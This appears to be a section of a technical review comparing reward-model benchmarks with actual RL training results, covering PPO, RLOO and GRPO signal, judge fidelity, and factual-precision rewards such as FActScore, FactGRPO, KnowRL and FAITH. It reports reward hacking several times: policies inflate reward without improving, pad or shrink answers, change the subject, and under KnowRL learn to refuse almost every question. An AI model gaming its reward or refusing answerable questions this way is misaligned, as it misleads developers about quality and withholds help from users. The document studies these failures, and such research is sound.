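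Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the results on nine tests, on which Tulu 3 8B SFT had averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, training data included the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
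| The same, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, trained on the Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark trained the policy model as well as one that scored 68.5. The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 answers, but they improved the policy model by about two points or less. Without the reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7. It is negative because of which reward models Malik and colleagues chose to include, so it isn't a general rule. RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations didn't predict the training results well either.

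Malik and colleagues blame a mismatch between the reward model and the policy model. The mismatch is subtle, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Using a different set of prompts to train the reward model also seems to have hurt, though less. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

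The experiment used only one policy model, so it can't show that the mismatch is the cause. The Llama-based reward models might give poor results with any policy model. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same reward models would help to settle this, since the Llama-based ones should then do best if the mismatch is the cause.

A reward model and a policy model can also work well together when they are built on different base models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a reward model on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and used it to train policy models based on Qwen3, a later generation. The 8-billion-parameter policy model's score on ArenaHard, a chat test, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. The reward model's size may have helped, because Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better. But when they used prompts unlike those in the reward model's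 training data, training often became unstable or collapsed.

Wang and colleagues selected their reward model mainly by its RewardBench score. Reward models with low scores usually led to poor policy models, but the one with the highest score didn't always lead to the best. Reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters all scored between 92.0% and 95.2%, even though style influenced the smaller ones more. Policy models trained with these smaller reward models lost more of their ArenaHard score after correction for style.

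Even the 72-billion-parameter reward model made the policy model worse at following exact instructions, an effect that the reward model's overall score of 95.2% does not show. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the same 8-billion-parameter policy model fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model encouraged qualities people like, which can conflict with strict instructions.

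### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. In the invented example below, two reward models rank four responses in the same order. The training signal is calculated as in the RLOO algorithm, which subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score.

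| Response | Model A: score | Model A: signal | Model B: score | Model B: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3.0 | +2.00 | 1.53 | +0.040 |
| Second | 2.0 | +0.67 | 1.51 | +0.013 |
| Third | 1.0 | −0.67 | 1.49 | −0.013 |
| Worst | 0.0 | −2.00 | 1.47 | −0.040 |

Both models have perfect accuracy, but Model B's signal is 50 times weaker. Multiplying its scores by 50 would fix this prompt, but it would also magnify every other score, including any very low scores it gives to nonsense that the policy model would never write. The differences that matter are those between responses the policy model is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the variance of the scores for one prompt, which is 1.25 for Model A and 0.0005 for Model B.

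Group relative policy optimization divides by the group's standard deviation, so it would give both models the same signal here, but the division also magnifies gaps that are only noise.

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

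Model B's variance is 1/2,500 of Model A's, which raises the bound about 14-fold. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates. For best-of-N sampling, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the selection depends only on how the model ranks the responses.

They then tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Because true quality is unknown, they substituted scores from ArmoRM, the classifier that led RewardBench in 2024. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy model's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They also made one reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

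| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined quality. After one pass, the improvement in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

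These correlations appear to come from only six reward models, and including the squeezed one partly explains the negative sign. Accuracy also matters more the longer training continues. With an imperfect reward model, quality eventually levelled off and could fall, because the policy model learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

Score variance depends on the policy model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several policy models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policy models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but this didn't produce the best responses because it was inaccurate.

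A benchmark with fixed responses can't measure how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses that a developer's own policy model writes to the same prompt. But developers can measure this without labels by having the policy model write several responses to each prompt and looking at the spread of the scores.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason, as the critique of the French Revolution answers showed. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how such verdicts affect training. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a cold one, but does so because the sympathetic response has bullet points. A policy model trained on such verdicts could learn to use more bullet points without its responses becoming more sympathetic.

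Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks, splitting the RewardBench 2 items into pairs. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each verdict and to check whether the judge's reasons matched it.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: right verdicts with wrong reasons | RRM-32B: right verdicts with wrong reasons |
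|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy model in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy model also improved on tests of science, code, instruction following and general chat, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. The RRM-32B run is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

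Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right. They report that it predicts training results far better than accuracy does. The first two rows below give their correlations, which appear to cover seven runs. The last two give correlations recalculated from their published scores, leaving out the run that collapsed.

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena votes |
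|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all runs | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, all runs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Accuracy predicts poorly mainly because of one run, but that is the kind of run a developer most needs to avoid, and accuracy gave no sign of trouble. Fidelity still predicts better when that run is excluded, though six or seven runs are too few to tell by how much. A correlation of 0.37 from seven runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

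The fidelity score may also partly measure resemblance to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and did the marking. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest share of wrong reasons, between 2% and 6%. This resemblance can't explain why a policy model collapsed, but the models' families might partly explain it. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy model, and Malik and colleagues would expect that to help.

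Training experiments also support checking a judge's reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge to give right verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its right verdicts that had wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only for right verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. The policy model's average score was 53.9 before reinforcement learning, 59.4 after training with the first judge and 61.7 after training with the second.

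### Factual precision, and how to raise it by saying less

For long factual answers, some developers calculate the reward by checking individual claims. FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a response into statements that each contain one fact and checks them against a source. The score is

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a history of the Suez Canal makes 50 claims and the source supports 40 of them, giving it a factual precision of 80%. If the policy model keeps only its five highest-confidence claims, precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses 35 true claims along with the ten false ones.

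In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write ten answers to each training question, then trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, averaged over six tests, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

A policy model can also raise precision by changing the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues' model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

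To prevent both kinds of reward hacking, they combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The table applies the formula to three invented answers about the canal, with λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms. J is set to 1 for the first answer and 0 for the other two.

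| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed history | 40 | 50 | 0.784 | 0.037 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Five safe facts | 5 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.85 |
| True facts about ships in general | 40 | 40 | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0 | 1.01 |

The combined reward ranks the detailed history above the five safe facts, which precision alone would not do. But the off-topic answer still scores highest, because a relevance bonus of 0.1 is too small to offset ten false claims. In this example, μ would have to be about 0.2 for the detailed history to rank first.

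Chen and colleagues trained the model with different versions of the reward. The win rate in the next table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
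| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision alone didn't shorten its answers in this experiment. It made more supported claims than before, perhaps because the 1 in the denominator lowers the reward for very short answers (a single true claim scores only 0.5). The lower win rate suggests that some of the added facts were irrelevant. Adding the detail term made this worse. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate as judged by GPT-4o.

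With the relevance term, precision rose by 23 points and GPT-4o still preferred the new answers slightly more than half the time. Chen and colleagues used a version of the claim checker VeriScore for both training and testing, which may favour their method. They did not have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, retrained five methods for making language models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method, which it calls FactGRPO. On a common set of tests with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, none substantially improved on the original model. The table shows results for three of the methods on 490 biography requests.

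| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, counting only relevant claims as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

The model trained with FAITH has the highest precision because it writes almost nothing. FAITH's training examples are short answers to quiz-style questions, and after training on them the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to three. FAITH's reward can also give credit for an incomplete answer.

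KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is below 1 whenever p is less than 2/3, so a model that would be right 60% of the time gets more reward by declining to answer. In four of the study's runs, the model came to refuse nearly every question. A run with the published settings and an extra stage of training beforehand avoided this. The version of KnowRL released by its developers also declined 93% of 500 factual questions. Its number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the calculation leaves out refusals.

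When asked for long answers, KnowRL's model wrote more and became less precise. Its reward was designed for short questions with an answer key, and most of it carried no useful signal on open-ended prompts.

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which supports the concern about changing the subject. It is less clear whether training made the model exploit this. About 36% of its biographies contained such claims, but a similar share of the other models' long answers did too. Discounting irrelevant claims lowered the trained model's precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model. On a second set of more varied questions, the trained model lost 15 points and the original 13.

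The results for FactGRPO don't reproduce the gain that Chen and colleagues reported, but they don't refute it either, because the study ran only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights.

The claim checker's verdicts are also uncertain. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers and changed their ranking. In a sample of 300 claims, counting only those on which two human annotators agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy model trained on such a reward would lose points for many true statements, especially ones that are hard to find online.

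### The missing test for long responses

None of the experiments in this section that relate benchmark scores to training results used Long-form RewardBench, DeepResearch RewardBench, LongJudgeBench or LFQA-E, so they don't show whether a reward model that scores well on one of these benchmarks also helps train a policy model to write better long answers.

A reward model that scores well on Long-form RewardBench or DeepResearch RewardBench may not produce a better policy model when used in training. A reward model with a length bias could score well on Long-form RewardBench and then train a policy model to pad its answers. A judge that emphasizes coverage, as DeepResearch RewardBench does, could reward a policy model for covering every expected point with invented statistics. Neither benchmark measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across a particular policy model's responses.

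A direct test would train the same policy model with many different reward models on prompts that call for long answers. Experts would then judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the developers would report answer length and the number of supported claims alongside precision. The reward models should come from both the policy model's own family and others, so that a mismatch between reward model and policy model isn't mistaken for a failure of the benchmark. Even 17 runs would give only a rough estimate, because an observed correlation of 0.5 between benchmark scores and expert judgments would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

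Starting with best-of-N sampling would be cheaper because it needs no training. A policy model could write 16 long answers to each of 100 prompts, and people could check all 1,600 once. At $4 per answer, this would cost $6,400, though answers of several thousand tokens would cost more to check. Developers could then reuse the checked answers to test any number of reward models and compare each model's results with its score on each long-form benchmark.
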